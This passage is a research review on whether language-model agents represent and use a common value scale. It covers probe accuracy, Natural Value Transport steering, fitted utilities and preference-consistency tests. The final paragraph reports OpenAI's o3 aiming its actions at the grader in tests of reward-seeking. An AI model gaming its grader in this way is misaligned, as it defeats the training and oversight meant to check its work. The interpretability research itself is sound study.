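Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation. In the grid, the lopsided figures show little except that the probe is right about 98% of the time or more. With a probe that accurate, nearly every mistake by the policy has to fall in the "only probe right" column.

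The shop is more informative because the probe is sometimes wrong there. If the policy relied on the signal the probe reads, it should pick the better product more often when the probe is right. The smaller Qwen model picked the better product 48% of the time when the probe was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. For the larger Qwen model, the figures were 50% and 48%, and for GPT-OSS they were 52% and 72%.

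### Reading a value and changing a choice

The researchers then tried to make the models use these values. They first steered along the probe's direction, using edits just large enough to change the probe's reading by a chosen amount. These edits had little effect on the policy at any layer. Larger edits along the same direction worked at some layers, but with no consistent pattern.

Their alternative, Natural Value Transport, starts from how activations change when values change. For the grid, they compared pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one square was blocked or free, and kept the pairs where this changed the distance to the goal for some other move. For the shop, they compared two products on the same page. They then fitted a matrix B so that

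Δh ≈ B Δv

where Δh is the difference in activations and Δv is the difference in value. To favor an action, they added B times the desired change in value. In later layers, this shifted the policy toward the action that the probe rated higher, and did so more consistently than the probe's direction. Random edits of the same size didn't reproduce the pattern, and neither did edits from a scrambled version of B.

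The direction a probe uses to read a value can differ from the direction in which activations move when the value changes. Suppose one unit carries x₁ = v + n and another carries x₂ = n, where v is the value and n is unrelated to it. The best probe for v computes x₁ − x₂, which cancels n, so its direction is (1, −1). But when v rises by 1, only x₁ changes, so the activations move along (1, 0). If the policy depends on x₁ + x₂, an edit along (1, −1) doesn't affect it, while an edit along (1, 0) has the same effect as a change in v.

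Finally, the researchers used the probe to pick an action at each decision and the learned transformation to push the model toward it. In the shop, the larger Qwen model's average reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452 on the 454 episodes, out of 1,502 tasks, that included a choice between several products. The other two models gained 0.028 and 0.041. In the grid, the smaller Qwen model reached the goal in 30 of 100 test maps, up from 14, and the other two reached it in six and nine more maps than before. Some of the grid improvement may have come from the researchers also replacing moves into known obstacles or off the map with the highest-scoring valid move.

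### Whose value the probe reads

Luo and colleagues conclude that these agents can represent useful values without reliably using them. However, the probe may have partly computed those values itself. The prompt gives the coordinates of the agent and the goal. If the activations encode those coordinates, a linear probe can score "up" as the goal's height minus the agent's, score the other moves in the same way, and rank them correctly in an open grid, even if the model never compared the moves.

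That shortcut fails when an obstacle forces a detour, and the probe still ranked moves well in those cases. This is the best evidence that the model computes something like value. But another linear probe recovered all 25 squares of the known map in 72% to 80% of states, so a value probe could also learn to subtract points for obstacles in particular places. A linear probe can't find shortest paths in general, but on a 5 × 5 grid an approximation might be good enough. A fair comparison would train the same kind of probe directly on the coordinates and the list of squares.

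The successful edits are also ambiguous because, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, changing the prompt may alter more than value. In the grid, the transformation comes from prompts in which a square became blocked, so adding it may make the model act as if an obstacle were in the way. The cheese vector raised the same problem in the maze agent.

The study also defines value by the task, so an agent could depart from the shortest route and still rank every move on a single scale of its own. The results count against the claim that these models choose by the task's value, but they leave open whether the models choose by some other single value. The models also had no reinforcement learning on the grid or the shop, so nothing had tied their actions to the rewards in those tasks. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about trained policies like those of the maze and Sokoban agents.

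### Mistakes that fit a wrong map

GPT-OSS writes out reasoning between reading the prompt and acting, and Luo and colleagues read its values before that reasoning. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, from February 2026, compared the same model's activations before and after reasoning, in fully visible grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. After reasoning, a non-linear probe's accuracy at reconstructing the map fell from about 75% to 60%, while accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Information that is easy to read at the end of the prompt may therefore be harder to find by the time the model acts.

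The February study also explains the agent's mistakes differently. On average, 57.9% of its wrong moves would have been right on the map that the probe decoded, which suggests that the agent often acted sensibly on an inaccurate internal map. But the real grid predicted its moves better overall (87%, against 82.5% for the decoded map), so the decoded map is at best a rough copy of whatever the model uses. The two explanations may apply to different cases, since Luo's grids were much smaller and the prompt listed the known squares.

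One result looks like evidence of a separate drive to collect keys. The researchers put a key in the grid but no door for it to open. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. But an agent with a single value that treated keys as slightly valuable in themselves would behave in much the same way. The researchers also did not vary how far out of its way the agent had to go to reach the key.

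The researchers tried to change the agent's moves by resampling, that is, by copying in activations from a grid with a different goal or starting square. This worked only when they did it in every layer at once.

### Two traits that probes read equally well

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) gives a clear example of a probe that predicts well but does not steer the model's behavior. Yap trained probes for five traits in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, using prompts written to bring out or suppress each trait. The probes for eagerness to use tools and for risk calibration (roughly, boldness) used the same layer and were almost equally accurate, with R² of 0.792 and 0.795. Their directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of −0.017.

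Yap then steered the model in 50 scenarios where it could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. At the best steering strength, the tool-use direction raised the average number of tool calls per scenario from 1.34 to 4.26, most of them web searches. The risk direction made the model ask for help less often, but other actions did not reliably replace these requests. Yap concludes that the risk probe found a pattern that accompanies bold behavior but does not cause it. The probe only had to classify prompts by type, so it may have detected nothing more than differences in wording.

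All five directions mainly made the model act on its own instead of asking the user. Yap calls this a single "agency axis", though the directions were nearly orthogonal. Behavior can therefore vary along what looks like one dimension without a single internal quantity behind it. The evidence for the axis is limited because two of the five behavioral measures depend on whether the model asked the user.

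*reward-lens* (2026) examined two reward models, which are networks built to output a single score for an answer during the training of language models. Even in these networks, a component's apparent contribution to the score did not predict the effect of intervening on that component.

### Utilities fitted to a model's choices

Researchers can start from a model's choices to find its own values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the right to own property. Each model had to choose an outcome by answering "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

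They then assumed that each outcome x has a utility that varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. As with Brown and Young's scores for objects, choices that formed many cycles would fit badly.

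Larger models were more decisive, and fitted utilities predicted their held-out choices better. Preference cycles fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the activations for that outcome alone. As models grew, the probes came to predict choices nearly as accurately as the fitted utilities did. The information is therefore present before the model processes the alternative, as a common scale would require. But the probes do not show that the model uses this information when choosing.

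In one of their results, GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later followed a hyperbolic curve, which fits poorly with a stable value over time. An agent that discounts this way might divide each amount by one plus the delay in months. It would prefer $1,000 now to $1,500 in a month, which it would value at $750. It would also prefer $1,500 in 13 months, valued at $107, to $1,000 in 12 months, valued at $77. A year later, it would reverse that second choice, much as the work-and-play agent kept putting off its work.

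### Do the utilities survive other tests?

Small changes in wording or option order can alter a model's choices. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (2025) reports that recent models can be very sensitive to both. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that negating a statement or switching the order of the answers makes responses less consistent. Averaging over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, removes a general bias toward one position. However, a model that always answered "A" would then be recorded as choosing each option half the time, so it would appear indifferent between every pair.

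Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found large inconsistencies when six models gave numerical estimates of a person's preferences, such as what the person would pay for a flight. No single utility function could reproduce the estimates. This is weaker evidence about the models' own values, because a model can be a poor judge of someone else's preferences.

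Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran something close to the sweetening test. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three worse and three better versions of each. They paired all seven versions with the same 30 rival outcomes and had models choose from each pair 20 times. A model passed the test for a given rival if its rate of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

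Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%. But when choosing between two versions of the same outcome, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time. The pass rate did not rise steadily with model size. Without reasoning, it was 25.3% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54.1% for Mini and 41.3% for the full model. With reasoning, the rates were 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, in the same order.

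A model can fail this test by changing one answer out of 20, but it passes if it always chooses the rival. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but its choices hardly changed as the outcomes improved. The base version of GLM-4.5 passed 10.1% of the time, although a curve that never falls fitted its choices closely (R² = 0.964). The results suggest a rough common ranking with many local errors, which is less consistent than Mazeika and colleagues claimed but more consistent than random answers.

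The more damaging result comes from a test outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

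Judges who did not know which outcome each text was written for preferred the text for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have written better, because texts written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. The models also responded to consequences. Texts written to fund a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts that had no cause attached.

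If all of a model's behavior depended on a single value, offering it something it ranks highly should have affected the quality of its writing. A defender of the single-value view could reply that these models do not treat writing quality as a way to obtain outcomes, and so never apply the value there. The models would then still have a common scale, but use it only for explicit choices.

### A direction that moves many choices

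The best evidence for a common scale in a language model comes from its choices between tasks. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose which of two tasks to do, fitted utilities to its choices, and trained a linear probe to predict those utilities. The probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 on new tasks and 0.83 on topics left out of training entirely, so a scale learned from some topics carried over to others.

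They then added the probe's direction to the text of one task and subtracted it from the other. Varying the strength of this edit moved the probability of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%. The change was similar when one task was harmful and the other harmless, and random directions had no effect. This is close to passing the mediation test, because one edit worked on many kinds of options.

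Luo and colleagues' probe direction may have failed where Gilg and colleagues' did not because the two probes were trained to predict different things. Luo's was trained on which action was better for the task, while Gilg's was trained on the model's own choices and so had a better chance of finding what drives those choices.

Some doubts remain. For pairs of harmless tasks, lowering one task along the direction could fully control the choice, but raising one had only a small effect. Gilg and colleagues suggest this is because the model already rates most such tasks near the top of its scale. The direction could also work partly by making the model more inclined to refuse a task, rather than by lowering its rating of the task. Swings from 1% to 99% also don't show whether equal edits to different goods have equal effects. Testing that would require small edits when the options are nearly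 tied.

The scale also depends on the role the model is playing. When the model was prompted to act as an evil character, its utilities correlated at −0.15 with its usual ones. The original probe, applied to the activations in that role, still predicted the evil character's utilities with a modest correlation of 0.24. A probe that tracked only the usual preferences should have shown a slightly negative correlation. Steering with the original direction also worked in all six roles the researchers tried. The model seems to reuse part of one scale while changing what ranks high on it.

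### Estimates of success in models trained by reinforcement learning

Language models trained by reinforcement learning are closer to the agents in the maze and chess studies. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) trained language models on problems with checkable answers and replaced the usual critic with a linear probe on the policy's activations. The probe also received a measure of how uncertain the model was about each word. It predicted the expected reward for a problem about as well as a separate critic the size of the policy, and often better.

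Using a probe's reading of an answer to set the baseline for that same answer would bias the training, so the researchers had the model answer each problem twice and used the activations from one answer to set the baseline for the other. The training algorithm uses the probe's estimate, but there is no evidence that the policy does, as with the separate actors in simpler games.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's performance depends on internal information about its likely success. They trained a probe to predict, before a model began its answer, whether the answer would be correct. The probe needed fewer than 1% of the units in a layer. They then set the probe's top 1% of units to zero in a Qwen model that had been trained to reason with reinforcement learning. Doing this in four layers, one at a time, reduced accuracy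 on a mathematics test from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%. Zeroing random units instead left accuracy at 74.6%. Zeroing the top units changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 percentage points.

The large drop does not show that the units represent value. They might represent something else that long reasoning needs, and a small disturbance has more chances to do damage over a long answer than a short one. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that their units may overlap with units with unusually large activations. They also found units that predict success in general-purpose models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so such units are not unique to models trained this way.

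We learn more by raising and lowering a value estimate than by deleting it. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) raised and lowered such an estimate in Qwen3-8B. They wrote conversations in which a model guesses a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. To find the axis, they subtracted the activations before the point where a paragraph satisfies the rule from those after it, then averaged the differences.

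On mathematics problems, pushing the activations toward low value made the model backtrack more often and made it less likely to say that its answer would be correct. Pushing them toward high value had the opposite effects. This signal looks like an estimate of V, the expected success from the current state, and the model's behavior depends on it.

The value axis does not seem to be a scale for comparing options. When Jiang and colleagues raised the value of one option in a list, the model did not choose it more often. After they trained models to prefer a particular word, that word scored highest on the axis in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%, but only when it appeared in the model's own answer. The axis seems to influence whether the model continues what it is doing, while something else determines what it picks.

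Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to represent the source of its reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that two versions of OpenAI's o3 aimed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42% of runs in tests designed to reveal this behavior. It also cites work by Anthropic in which steering against a model's representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training. This resembles a goal representation, but to count as a unified value, it would also have to determine which way of satisfying the grader the model chooses.
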